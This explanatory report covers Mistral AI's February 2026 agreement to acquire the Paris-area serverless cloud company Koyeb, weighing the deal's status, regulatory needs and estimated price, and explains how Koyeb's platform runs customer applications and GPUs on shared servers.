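# Mistral AI's purchase of the serverless cloud company Koyeb (February 2026)

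## Mistral, Koyeb and the layers of an AI cloud

On 17 February 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, announced a definitive agreement to buy Koyeb, a company of about sixteen people just outside Paris. A definitive agreement is a signed, binding contract of sale that takes effect only once its conditions are met. Koyeb ran a serverless cloud, which meant that customers handed over a program and Koyeb's software found a server for it, started it and kept it running. Koyeb (2026) told its customers that the purpose of the deal was to speed up Mistral Compute, the computing capacity and cloud software that Mistral had begun to offer in June 2025. Mistral did not disclose the price. Koyeb was Mistral's first acquisition, according to TechCrunch's *Mistral AI buys Koyeb in first acquisition to back its cloud ambitions*. In May Mistral announced an agreement to buy Emmi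 AI, which builds AI models of physical processes (Mistral AI, *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry*, 2026).

### Mistral in February 2026

Mistral was founded in 2023 and became known for its open-weight models. It publishes the weights of these models, the numbers they compute with, so that anyone can download and run them. Customers still need machines to run the models on, and Mistral intended to sell that computing capacity too, through Mistral Compute.

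Before the Koyeb deal, investors last valued Mistral in September 2025. It raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% and became the main shareholder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part. The $13.8 billion valuation in American reports of the Koyeb deal is the same figure in dollars. Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

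Six days before the Koyeb announcement, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, which implies sales of about $33 million in that month. Mistral's customers included more than 100 large organisations, among them HSBC, TotalEnergies and ASML, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*.

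In the February interview, Mensch also said he was aiming for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, which is again a rate. At Davos in January he had forecast more than €1 billion (about $1.2 billion) of revenue over the whole year, according to Telecomlive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). That is harder to reach. If the run rate climbed in a straight line from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, sales for the calendar year would be somewhat under $700 million, so Mistral could hit the February target and still miss the January forecast by a wide margin. Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* confuses the two and gives $1 billion as the revenue target for 2026.

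### What a chatbot runs on

A heating-repair firm with a dozen staff might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about boilers and appointments. It can use an existing model, perhaps one of Mistral's, instead of training its own. Each time a customer types a question, a computer runs the model to produce the answer, a step called inference.

Ordinary processors are slow at inference with a large model, so the work usually goes to GPUs, chips that do many similar calculations at once. Most AI models are both trained and run on GPUs. The model should fit into the GPU's own memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a GPU with 24 gigabytes would be enough for the heating firm and leave some room for the conversation.

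An AI chat service runs on a stack of layers. The lowest is the data centre, with its grid connection, cooling and network lines, and the industry measures this layer in megawatts. The next layer up is chips and servers.

The third layer is software that assigns machines to programs. It picks a server for the chatbot and keeps the chatbot separate from other customers' programs on the same machine. It starts extra copies when many boilers fail on a cold morning, and restarts the chatbot on another server if one breaks. The next layer up is model serving, which loads the weights into GPU memory, queues questions from several visitors and returns the answers. The top layer is the application, which for the heating firm means the chat window, the price list and the instructions that keep the model on the subject of boilers.

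The firm can buy in at any layer, and its choice determines how much of the work it keeps. It could use its own server in the back office, which is called on-premises hosting. Customers' messages would never leave the building, but the firm's staff would have to look after every layer. It could rent a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine in a data centre without the provider's virtualisation layer. The provider would then look after the building and the hardware, but the firm would still have to install and maintain the software. With a serverless provider, the firm supplies a container (the program packaged with everything it needs to run) and the provider manages everything beneath it. Koyeb wrote in 2022 that it used the word "serverless" because it hid the servers completely from the customer. The firm could also run no model at all and pay a company such as Mistral for each answer.

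These choices make a large difference to the bill. In November 2025 Koyeb (2025) cut its price for the L40S, a mid-range Nvidia GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, from $1.55 to $1.20 an hour, billed by the second. Running one continuously for a 30-day month costs the heating firm $864. If the platform stops the chatbot whenever nobody is writing, and the chatbot runs for a total of three hours a day, the cost falls to $108. This saving depends on questions arriving in clumps, because it isn't practical to shut the chatbot down between questions a minute apart. Customers who write while the chatbot is stopped also have to wait for it to start again.

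### Koyeb before the deal

Koyeb's founders, Yann Léger, Édouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard, came from the lower layers of the cloud business. All three had helped build and sell cloud services at Scaleway, which had the financial backing of its parent, the French telecoms group Iliad. Koyeb counts them among Scaleway's founding team. Scaleway began by renting out bare-metal servers, according to the conference biography in All Things Open's *Yann Léger*. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle says Léger became a managing director there, Chatelard ran research and development and later the engineering group that kept the service running, and Bonlieu was vice president for product marketing.

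Koyeb's first product, which opened for early access in July 2020, processed data rather than hosting applications. A customer could set up a chain of steps (take in a photograph, shrink it, recognise what is in it, store the result) and Koyeb ran the chain. The customer chose where to keep the data, with Amazon, Google, Scaleway or several others. The founders were betting on "multicloud", or spreading one company's work over several cloud providers. Koyeb had a little over 100 users. For readers without a technical background, Station F's *Koyeb raises €1.4 million to build the next generation multi-cloud provider* (2020) compares the service to Zapier, which links one web application to another. That November Koyeb let customers add their own containers and small functions to the ready-made steps (Koyeb, 2020), which was already a move towards general hosting.

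Early in 2021 the company began work on a platform that hosted whole applications, and in May 2022 it opened the platform to everyone. By then about 3,000 applications were running on it, all from one location in Paris. Koyeb had also moved down a layer, from coordinating other companies' clouds to running customers' programs on bare-metal servers with its own software, each program inside a small virtual machine. In Koyeb's *We raised $7M to Simplify App Deployment with our Global Serverless Platform* (2023), the founders explained that a service built on top of one of the big clouds has to accept that cloud's technical choices and prices. The standard contract of June 2024, Koyeb's *Master Services Agreement* (2024), still describes the product as a "multi-cloud platform".

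Koyeb had offered AI inference for less than two years when Mistral bought it, and had learned most of what it knew from hosting ordinary web applications. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs in Private Preview* (2024) announced its first GPUs, for selected customers, in April 2024. That June, Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs Public Preview* (2024) opened the service to everyone and added Nvidia's A100 and H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By February 2026 Koyeb counted tens of thousands of applications on servers in ten locations, and it had recently added sandboxes, closed-off environments where AI agents can run code.

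Koyeb did all this on about $8.6 million, raised in two rounds. Mistral raised more than 200 times as much in its September 2025 round alone. Koyeb's first round, in October 2020, brought in €1.4 million, or about $1.6 million (Koyeb, 2020). The French venture fund ISAI led it, and most of the other backers were individuals who knew the industry. They included Zachary Smith, who ran the bare-metal business of the data-centre company Equinix, and Xavier Niel, the majority owner of Iliad, which owns the founders' former employer. The second round, in November 2023, raised $7 million. The Paris venture capital firm Serena led it, and ISAI, Samsung Next and the database company MongoDB also invested (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

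Koyeb began in 2019, although some published accounts give later years. Koyeb wrote "When we started Koyeb in 2019" in a July 2020 post, and its funding announcement that October dated the start to one year earlier. Station F, a Paris start-up campus whose founders' programme Koyeb had joined, also gives 2019. The company's registration number, 850 183 948, is consistent with that year, since French registration numbers run roughly in sequence. The state directory Annuaire des Entreprises dates a company with a slightly lower number to 15 April 2019, and Insee's *SITUATION AU REPERTOIRE SIRENE* (2026) dates one with a slightly higher number to 2 May. Koyeb was therefore probably registered in late April 2019. TechCrunch and the company database Craft give 2020, the year Koyeb gained its first product and first investors. In the February 2026 announcement, the founders wrote that they had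 "set out" in 2021, the year work started on the hosting platform that Mistral bought.

Koyeb's customer contract lists its registered office at 9 rue des Longs Prés in Boulogne-Billancourt, a separate town on the south-western edge of Paris, though press reports call the company "Paris-based". RIPE NCC's *Koyeb SAS*, an entry in the European internet address registry, has the same address.

### Where the two companies met

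Set against the layers under the heating firm's chatbot, the two companies looked like this in the week of the announcement:

| Layer | Mistral | Koyeb |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | 40 megawatts of capacity as a first step; a $1.4 billion investment in Sweden just announced | No data centres of its own that it mentioned |
| Chips and servers | 18,000 Nvidia GPUs as a first step | Bare-metal servers in ten locations, some with GPUs |
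| Software that allots machines | Some tools within Mistral Compute | Its main product |
| Model serving | Its own models | Whatever model the customer brought |
| Applications | Products and projects for large organisations | The customers' own |

Some cells in the table are less certain than others. Koyeb never wrote that it owned no buildings, but a company with $8.6 million could hardly have built ten data centres, so it must have placed its machines in other people's. Mistral also had something in its third cell already. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) mentions that Mistral Compute came with software for tasks such as managing encryption keys, and that Mistral had its own sandbox for users of its coding models, which it planned to improve with Koyeb's.

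The two companies also shared some customers, since people were already running Mistral's models on Koyeb before the sale. For the heating firm, the combined company could supply the model, the GPU and the software that starts and stops the chatbot. The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* likens the purchase to adding a transmission to an engine. The comparison works if the engine is the GPUs rather than the models, because Koyeb's software delivers the hardware's computing power to customers in usable amounts.

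Koyeb rented out GPUs in units of eight at most, often to customers not much bigger than the heating firm. Mistral was installing 18,000 GPUs, partly for large organisations that wanted to train models as well as run them. It expected Koyeb's platform to become a core part of the service.

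## What was signed, what had to be approved and what it may have cost

When Mistral announced the purchase, it had signed the definitive agreement but did not yet own Koyeb. The shares and the money change hands at a separate step, called closing. Koyeb said at the end of its announcement that completion was "subject to closing conditions", so signing and closing did not fall on the same day, as they sometimes do in small deals.

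Press reports described the status of the deal differently. On 17 February, SiliconANGLE reported that Mistral "has acquired" Koyeb, which describes a completed purchase. Two other outlets described only a signed agreement. Techzine repeated the wording of Mistral's press release, that the company had "entered into a definitive agreement" to acquire Koyeb, and Landauro (2026) wrote for Reuters, in *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb*, that Mistral had "agreed to buy" it.

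If the heating firm had its chatbot on Koyeb that week, its supplier still belonged to the founders and their investors. A notice about the sellers' lawyers in the legal directory Chambers describes the deal as a sale of shares. In a share sale, the company keeps its contracts, staff, software and debts, and only its owner changes. After closing, the firm's contract would still be with Koyeb, but Mistral would control Koyeb. Mistral agreed to buy the whole company, though it could have bought only the software and hired the engineers, leaving the customers and any liabilities with the sellers.

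### What Mistral announced

In the release, Mistral called the deal a step in its mission "to build a full-stack AI champion", meaning a company that supplies several layers of AI, from data centres to applications. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technology officer, said Koyeb would contribute to "building a true AI Cloud".

Techzine also reported more practical plans. Koyeb's product and engineers would support Mistral's sandboxes and its MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to AI models through the Model Context Protocol standard. They would also help Mistral install its models on customers' premises, get more work out of its GPUs and handle more inference.

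These aims are easier to check than the slogans, and several have little to do with renting computing capacity to outsiders. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own servers does not need to rent anything from Mistral Compute. Better use of GPUs would lower the cost of running Mistral's own chatbot as well as the cost of serving outside customers. Koyeb might therefore have been worth buying even if Mistral Compute found few customers. Koyeb described the plan more narrowly to its own customers, saying the whole team would be "fully dedicated to working on Mistral Compute".

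The team was to join Mistral's engineering group in March 2026, two to six weeks after the announcement. Koyeb expected its platform to start moving into Mistral Compute "in the coming months".

The French law firm Walter Billet Avocats advised Koyeb and the sellers. According to the Chambers notice, the sellers were the founders and the financial shareholders, including Serena and ISAI, which had led Koyeb's funding rounds. The firm assigned four lawyers to the corporate side and a partner, Alan Walter, to intellectual property and technology. Koyeb's smaller investors presumably sold too, since a buyer that wants full control normally insists on buying every share. Serena had also led the seed round of Emmi AI, which Mistral agreed to buy three months later, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*.

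### Thirteen people or sixteen

Mistral wrote in the release that Koyeb's "three co-founders and its highly experienced 13-member team" would join. Landauro took this to mean 13 employees plus three founders, and SiliconANGLE also reported a 16-person team. Techzine counted 13 people, including the founders.

Sixteen is the more natural reading, because someone who meant 13 people in all would have had little reason to join the founders and the team with "and". The two-to-one majority among the outlets is almost no evidence, since all three reporters were probably working from the same sentence. The Reuters story also has errors elsewhere. It gives Mistral's valuation as $11.7 billion, though the figure is in euros, and describes Koyeb's business as "cloud services without servers", though Koyeb ran servers in ten locations. A staff list from February 2026 would settle the number.

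### Whether a regulator had to approve

The "closing conditions" may not include regulatory approval. Neither Koyeb, in its post, nor Landauro mentioned a regulator, and the conditions in a sale like this are often private matters rather than regulatory ones. A buyer may want the founders to sign employment contracts first, or an important supplier to accept the change of owner. If the buyer pays partly in new shares, its shareholders may have to vote to issue them.

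The most obvious public approval would be merger clearance, which certain purchases need from a competition authority before they close. The Autorité de la concurrence reviews deals in France, while the European Commission handles deals of European scale. Both select deals mainly by turnover, and their main tests require at least two of the companies involved to have large sales of their own. Under those tests, the purchase would have needed review only if Koyeb, as well as Mistral, had large sales.

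It almost certainly wasn't. GetLatka, a database of software companies' revenues, puts Koyeb's 2025 revenue at $2.6 million, or about €2.2 million. This is a weak source because its chart combines revenue with annual recurring revenue, so the number may be an annual rate reached in September rather than a year's sales.

Koyeb's own prices provide a rough check on GetLatka's revenue figure of $2.6 million. One L40S GPU rented out nonstop at $1.20 an hour brings in about $10,500 a year, so it would take roughly 250 of them to earn $2.6 million. Ten times that revenue would take about 2,500 GPUs, which a company that had raised $8.6 million could hardly have supplied. Koyeb also rented out ordinary processors, so this calculation is only a guide to scale. Even at ten times GetLatka's figure, Koyeb's revenue would have fallen short of the French threshold, and the European threshold is higher.

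The timetable also makes a review unlikely, though it is weaker evidence. In 2025 the private equity firm Cinven needed French clearance when it bought control of the company TopSky. Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 25-DCC-236 du 10 octobre 2025* (2025) shows that Cinven signed a promise to buy on 23 July, the authority had a complete file on 16 September, and it issued its decision on 10 October. The process took 79 days, even with a simplified decision. If Mistral had signed on 17 February and a review had taken as long, the decision would have come in early May, well after Koyeb's engineers were due to arrive.

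However, Mistral could have prepared its file before the announcement. The authority needed only 24 days once it had all of Cinven's papers, and 24 days from 17 February is 13 March. A March start was therefore just possible even with a review.

France also screens foreign purchases of companies that work on sensitive technology. Mistral is French, and ASML's 11% stake was well short of control, so this screening would not have applied unless another foreign investor controlled Mistral. Most likely no regulator had to approve the deal, and the conditions were private ones between Mistral and the sellers.

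### Whether the deal closed

Most of what has appeared since February is poor evidence that the deal closed. In the undated Chambers notice, the sellers "have concluded an agreement" and Koyeb's technology and teams "will soon" become part of Mistral, wording that fits the weeks after signing. Tech.eu's *Koyeb*, a database entry, lists the company as sold in February 2026, the month of the announcement, so Tech.eu may have treated the announcement as the sale.

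Reporters were still describing the Koyeb deal in two ways in September, when Mistral bought Pimento, a Paris company whose software produces advertisements. Dina (2026), in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, described Mistral as "agreeing to buy" Koyeb in February. A few days later, Kitson (2026), in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*, wrote that Mistral had bought it. Neither was writing about the legal status of the Koyeb deal, and Kitson's article once misspells the company's name as "Oyeb", so their choice of verb is weak evidence of that status.

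French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb* provides better evidence that the deal closed. It reports that disclosures made after the announcement show what Mistral paid and how it structured the deal. Buyers normally pay at closing, so the sale very probably went through, although none of these sources gives a date.

### The price

Mistral and Koyeb did not disclose a price in February. In its May article on Emmi, French Tech Journal gave an "estimated" valuation of €24.3 million (about $29 million) for the Koyeb deal. The figure was probably calculated from documents, since it is unusually precise for an estimate and the publication refers elsewhere to disclosures and to Koyeb's history of filings. However, the figure comes from a single publication, and the word "valuation" does not make clear how much of the sum was cash.

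Two reported prices for the Pimento deal differ by more than a factor of three. The news site L'Informé reported about €3.8 million. A day later Sifted, which covers European start-ups, reported €12.7 million in cash and shares, citing documents it had reviewed. Dina noted that L'Informé's figure might or might not include shares, and that Mistral had confirmed neither number. Kitson, citing a third outlet, Konsulteer, broke the price down into €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and 244,786 new Mistral shares for the rest. The cash part is close to L'Informé's number, so both reports may well have been right, with L'Informé giving the cash and Sifted the total.

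Kitson's breakdown also implies two different values for Pimento. If €3.6 million bought 48% of the company, the whole was worth €7.5 million. The owners of the other 52% received shares worth about €9.1 million, which implies €17.5 million for the whole. Pimento had no single price per share, perhaps because the people who were going to work for Mistral got better terms than the investors who were leaving. Koyeb may not have had one either, so the €24.3 million could be the total that Mistral paid, or a value for the whole company calculated from one part of the payment.

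If the figure is right, the sum was small for Mistral, at about 0.2% of its September 2025 valuation. It comes to €1.5 million per person if 16 people joined, or €1.9 million if 13 did. It is about 11 times the revenue GetLatka reports for Koyeb, whereas investors had valued Mistral at about 35 times the annualised revenue it announced in February. Mistral was growing extremely fast, which justifies some of that gap, but the comparison helps to explain why French Tech Journal called the purchase a "bargain acquihire", meaning a purchase made mainly to hire the staff.

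The $8.6 million that Koyeb had raised is a poor guide to the price and does not set a minimum. Investors gave Koyeb that money to spend on engineers and servers, and a buyer pays for what the spending produced, which may be worth less than it cost. Venture investors usually hold shares that entitle them to their money back before anyone else is paid, so if Mistral had offered $5 million, investors with such shares would have received all of it and the founders nothing. The founders would have had good reason to refuse, but companies do accept such offers when they are running out of cash.

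The amount raised does not set a ceiling either, because investors buy only part of a company. If the $7 million that Koyeb raised in 2023 bought 20% of it, the investors valued the company at $35 million, which is more than French Tech Journal's figure. If it bought 30%, they valued Koyeb at about $23 million and would have made a modest gain at that price. They would have broken even with a stake of about 24%, assuming that every share fetched the same price and that Koyeb issued no more shares in between. Without the size of the stake, it is impossible to tell from the amount raised whether the 2023 investors made or lost money. Tech.eu's entry understates that amount, giving a total of €1.4 million, because it leaves out the 2023 round.

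How well the sellers did also depends on whether they took Mistral shares, as some of Pimento's owners did. Mistral's September 2026 round valued its existing shares at about €18 billion, compared with €11.7 billion for the whole company a year earlier. A Koyeb founder who took €1 million in Mistral shares instead of cash in early 2026, at the 2025 price, would have had shares worth about €1.5 million by September, or somewhat less if Mistral issued many other shares in the meantime.

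Filed accounts could narrow this down. A French company that pays with new shares has to register the capital increase, which may be how some details of these deals became public. Mistral's accounts for 2026 should also cover the Koyeb purchase, but at 0.2% of Mistral's value, it may be too small to be listed separately.

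## How Koyeb runs an application on shared servers

Koyeb ran many customers' programs on the same physical servers. Customers never chose a server or logged in to one, an arrangement called "serverless", though cloud companies use the word for rather different products.

### What counts as serverless

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, did much to popularize the term "serverless" with Lambda, which it launched in 2014. According to AWS, customers of every Lambda product manage no servers and pay only for what they use, and AWS handles networking and isolation.

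A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical server can run several. A customer who rents one still has a server to manage. DigitalOcean's *GPU Droplet Availability by Region* describes each virtual machine that a customer creates as a new server. If the heating firm rented one for its chatbot, it would have to maintain the software, as on a bare-metal server, and pay for the machine even when nobody was using the chatbot.

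Managed Kubernetes takes over part of that work. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a group of servers, called a cluster, and restarts containers that fail. In the managed version, the provider operates the software that controls the cluster. The firm would usually still choose the number and size of the servers it rents, and pay for them even when they were idle. It would also have to write the configuration and plan upgrades, which is a lot of administration for one chatbot.

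Lambda meets the whole definition, but it restricts what the program can do. The customer supplies a function, which AWS runs when a request arrives and stops if it reaches a time limit. AWS set the limit at 60 seconds in 2014 and raised it to 15 minutes by 2018 and to 30 minutes in November 2026. A standard function can have at most 10 gigabytes of memory, according to AWS's *Lambda quotas*, so the firm's 16-gigabyte model would not fit. Koyeb accepts an ordinary container and keeps it running for as long as the customer wants.

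Running a model server on a GPU looks very much like renting a machine. The server loads the model into the GPU's memory and then stays running, perhaps for weeks, to answer questions. Nobody else can use that GPU in the meantime, and the firm pays the same for its L40S whether the chatbot answers a thousand questions in an hour or none. DigitalOcean rents out the same type of GPU in a virtual machine.

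The difference is that Koyeb finds a server with a free L40S, maintains the operating system and moves the chatbot if the server breaks. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs*, from January 2026, calls all its GPU instances (running copies of an application) "fully serverless". Koyeb can stop an idle application and add copies when requests, open connections or response times increase. If the firm turns off the automatic stopping, Koyeb still looks after the server, but the firm pays as much as it would for a rented machine, so "fully serverless" no longer describes the billing.

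AWS has run into the same problem. In November 2026 it began offering Lambda functions on GPU machines, and it charges the machine's standard price plus a management fee.

### From the firm's code to a running chatbot

Koyeb's system consists of a control plane, which receives customers' instructions and works out what has to happen, and a data plane, which is the servers that run customers' programs. In 2021 Koyeb wrote that its design goal was for the data plane to support millions of containers on thousands of servers, far more than it had at the time.

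The heating firm starts by sending the control plane a short description of the application it wants to run. Koyeb's *Building a global deployment platform is hard, here is why* shows that this includes a name, the container image (the packaged file from which a container starts), the amount of memory, the number of copies and the network port the program will listen on. Instead of an image, the firm can name a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Koyeb then builds the image from the code and stores it in a registry, a server that holds images until a machine needs them.

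The control plane saves the description in a database. A background program called a worker then reads it and splits it by region. If the firm wants one copy of the application in Frankfurt and two larger ones in Paris, the worker creates a separate order for each city.

Each order goes to Nomad, a scheduling program that decides which server runs each job. Every region has its own central Nomad servers, and each physical machine runs a small Nomad agent. The central servers choose a machine, and the agent there starts the chatbot and keeps reporting on its state. If the machine fails, Nomad starts the chatbot on another one.

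The agent first creates a microVM, a small virtual machine, and then starts the container inside it. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A hostile program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel can access other containers' data. A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor helps enforce the boundary around the microVM.

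However, conventional virtual machines take minutes to start, compared with seconds for a container, according to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*. A microVM imitates only the few devices a server program needs, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. The heating firm's chatbot can share a server with a stranger's untested code without sharing a kernel, and the firm doesn't have to change its container.

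The last step connects the chatbot to the network. Koyeb uses a service mesh, a layer of software that links programs on many servers and encrypts the traffic between them. A program called Kuma manages the mesh and puts a small proxy, or sidecar, next to each microVM. The sidecar fetches its settings from the Kuma control plane for the region and blocks any traffic those settings do not allow. If the firm also keeps its price list in a database on Koyeb, the chatbot can reach that database by name through the mesh, even if the database is in another region.

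### From a customer's question to the chatbot

Suppose a homeowner in Lyon types a question into the chat window. Koyeb's *Building a Multi-Region Service Mesh with Kuma/Envoy, Anycast BGP, and mTLS* (2021) describes the route a request takes.

The homeowner's browser looks up the firm's web address and gets a numerical address shared by many servers around the world. These servers make up Koyeb's edge network, which had 55 locations in 2021. Internet providers' routing systems send the request to one of the servers, usually a nearby one. Commercial agreements between network operators also influence routing, so the path is not always the shortest. The edge servers pass traffic on but do not run customers' programs.

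The browser sets up its encrypted connection with the edge server, which saves time because the two are close together. If the edge server has a stored copy of the requested file, such as the firm's logo, it can return it at once, but the answer to a new question about a leaking boiler has to come from the chatbot.

The control plane then gives the edge server the nearest location where the chatbot is running, and the edge server stores it for later requests. The edge server forwards the question to a gateway in, say, Frankfurt, and the gateway picks one of the chatbot's copies if there are several. The sidecar beside that copy receives the question, decrypts it and passes it into the microVM. The answer goes back through the gateway and the same edge server.

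Both ends of every connection between the edge, the gateway and the sidecar must prove their identity with a certificate. Koyeb wanted this because it planned to run on other companies' networks and did not want to have to trust them.

If a machine or a whole data centre fails, Nomad can restart the chatbot elsewhere in the same region. For a GPU application, this presumably works only if a suitable GPU is free there. If the whole Frankfurt region fails, the chatbot goes offline unless the firm has also deployed it in another region, because Koyeb runs a separate Nomad cluster for each region. Koyeb separated the clusters so that one broken cluster could not bring down the others, accepting that Nomad could no longer move programs between regions by itself.

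If the global part of the control plane fails, customers cannot deploy anything new, but Koyeb says their existing applications keep running. Its engineers once accidentally deleted the entire global cluster in their test system, and the test regions kept working. This is decent evidence, though the test system had no real traffic. In the 2021 design, an edge server needed the control plane the first time it looked for an application. Unless Koyeb has changed that, an outage could cut off visitors whose edge server had not yet stored the chatbot's location.

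### Why customers' programs left Kubernetes

Koyeb first ran everything on Kubernetes, including customers' programs. In July 2021, after two years of operating Kubernetes clusters, it explained why it had moved customers' programs to Nomad and microVMs.

Isolation became a problem once customers could upload their own containers. Koyeb first tried gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel, and found its performance disappointing. It then looked at Firecracker, AWS's open-source software for running microVMs, but considered using it with Kubernetes too experimental.

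To run in several zones, Koyeb would also have needed a complete Kubernetes cluster, with its own control plane, in each one. It had to upgrade Kubernetes about every two months, and testing each upgrade was turning into a full-time job. This was a lot of work for a company that still had only about sixteen people when it was sold.

Koyeb wrote that the Kubernetes agent used between 10% and 25% of the memory on each server, while its new system used about 100 megabytes. On a server with 256 gigabytes, the change would free about 26 to 64 gigabytes for paying customers. It is hard to believe that a single agent used that much. The percentages may come from small servers or include memory that Kubernetes reserves. Koyeb did not give the server size or say whether the 100 megabytes included the sidecar beside each application, so the claim that the new system uses less memory is more reliable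 than the size of the saving.

Some of the other arguments for the move have also weakened since. Koyeb praised Nomad for handling several zones without extra work, but it later chose to run one Nomad cluster per region, which limits that benefit to data centres within a region. Isolation has become easier under Kubernetes, because Kata Containers, a tool that Koyeb later adopted, can also run containers in virtual machines there. A company starting today might reasonably stay with Kubernetes, but the move made sense for Koyeb in 2021, when it had a small team and ran strangers' code on its servers.

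Koyeb kept the control plane on Kubernetes. If the control plane ran on Koyeb's own platform, the software that starts programs would have to be running already to start itself after a complete shutdown. The objections to Kubernetes also matter much less here, because the control plane contains only Koyeb's own code, with no customer code to isolate, and runs in a few places instead of on every server.

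Kubernetes gained a larger role when Koyeb expanded beyond Europe. Nomad and Kuma constantly exchange messages with the servers, and they work badly over long distances. Koyeb therefore set up a Kubernetes cluster on each continent to host the regional control planes, aiming for a delay of at most 40 milliseconds between these and the data centres they manage. To open a region, Koyeb then loaded configuration files into the continent's cluster and connected bare-metal servers to it. Frankfurt, the first such region, took months. Washington took less than a month, and in the summer of 2023 Koyeb added San Francisco, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore in half the time that Washington alone had taken.

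If Koyeb could open a region on rented servers within weeks, it could probably get its platform running on Mistral's servers fairly quickly too. Making full use of thousands of connected GPUs is a different task, which these descriptions don't cover.

### Making room for GPUs

Koyeb's microVMs originally ran on Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, which is a program that creates virtual machines and provides their virtual devices. AWS built Firecracker for Lambda and kept it small, which makes it fast and gives attackers less code to exploit.

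GPUs did not fit into this design because Firecracker had no PCI passthrough, the usual way to give a virtual machine a GPU. PCI is the standard connection between a computer and add-on hardware such as GPUs, and passthrough gives a virtual machine direct control of the physical device. No other virtual machine can then share that device, according to OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests*, a manual for open-source cloud software.

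Koyeb preferred a single system for both ordinary programs and GPUs. Its *Scale-to-Zero* (2025) reports that it replaced Firecracker with Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor, whose documentation describes how to assign a physical device directly to a virtual machine. Koyeb did not say when it switched, but it had been renting out GPUs since April 2024, so it probably switched around then or ran two systems for a while.

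Koyeb also added Kata Containers, which makes a virtual machine look like an ordinary container to the software above it. When Nomad starts the heating firm's chatbot, it sends the job to containerd, a widely used program that manages containers on a machine. Containerd hands the job to Kata, which has Cloud Hypervisor create the microVM. Koyeb can therefore replace Cloud Hypervisor without rebuilding everything above it, and it wrote that it might. But Koyeb's engineers had to modify Kata to get idle applications to stop and wake properly.

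A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News responded to Koyeb's explanation by saying that Firecracker had since gained PCI passthrough, probably referring to the "PCI support" added in Firecracker 1.13.0. According to Firecracker's release notes, this support is a new way of connecting its existing virtual devices, such as disks and network cards. It does not let a microVM use a physical GPU.

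Firecracker's support for real passthrough was still in development in mid-2026. ShadowCurse (2026), a Firecracker developer, wrote the code that spring and named GPUs among the devices it would support. The proposal was still open in June, and the release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0, published that month, do not list the feature. Under the proposal, Firecracker also cannot save a snapshot of a microVM that has a physical device attached. Koyeb hoped to use snapshots to wake GPU applications quickly, so even the finished feature would have met only part of its needs. Koyeb's reason for leaving Firecracker was therefore sound at the time, and the reply to it was wrong.

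The new PCI option also had a security flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported that someone with full control inside a microVM could crash the monitor that ran it and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host server. The flaw affected only users who had switched the option on, and AWS fixed it. It did not expose any AWS service, and Koyeb had moved to Cloud Hypervisor by then. Still, the software that isolates a microVM can have security flaws, even if it has fewer than a shared kernel.

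### Locations, servers and GPUs in 2026

Koyeb counted ten locations in its February announcement. Two months later, its *Regions* listed six core regions: Frankfurt, Paris, Washington, Singapore, Tokyo and one of Amazon's own regions in northern Virginia. Washington and northern Virginia are practically the same place. Koyeb also offered paying customers some preview regions, which presumably account for the rest of the ten.

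Koyeb seems to have rented its servers, at least in its early years. In 2021 it decided against installing its own machines because there were enough companies to rent from. It described itself then as a cloud provider built "on top of other cloud service providers". When it closed its original location at the end of 2022, it gave the servers back. It may have bought some of its later GPU servers, but in 2026 it still ran a region on Amazon's cloud.

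The GPU range had become wide for such a small company. In April 2026 Koyeb's *Pricing Calculator* listed ten kinds of Nvidia GPU, starting at $0.50 an hour. These were some of the main ones:

| GPU | Memory per GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Most GPUs in one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 48 GB | $1.20 | 1 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $1.60 | 8 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | $2.20 | 1 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $3.00 | 8 |
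| B200 | 180 GB | $5.50 | 1 |

An instance with eight H200 GPUs costs $24 an hour. Its price, number of processor cores and amount of ordinary memory are all exactly eight times those of an instance with one H200, so Koyeb was probably dividing standard eight-GPU servers into equal slices. A customer who takes all eight slices has the server to itself. The eight GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. A larger model would have to be compressed or spread over several instances.

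Prices and GPU types are the best-supported details here, because customers could order from Koyeb's price list. The numbers of applications and locations and the memory savings come only from Koyeb, and press reports don't independently confirm them. For example, ITdaily's *Mistral AI expands AI infrastructure with acquisition of Koyeb* gives the same numbers of applications and locations without citing another source.

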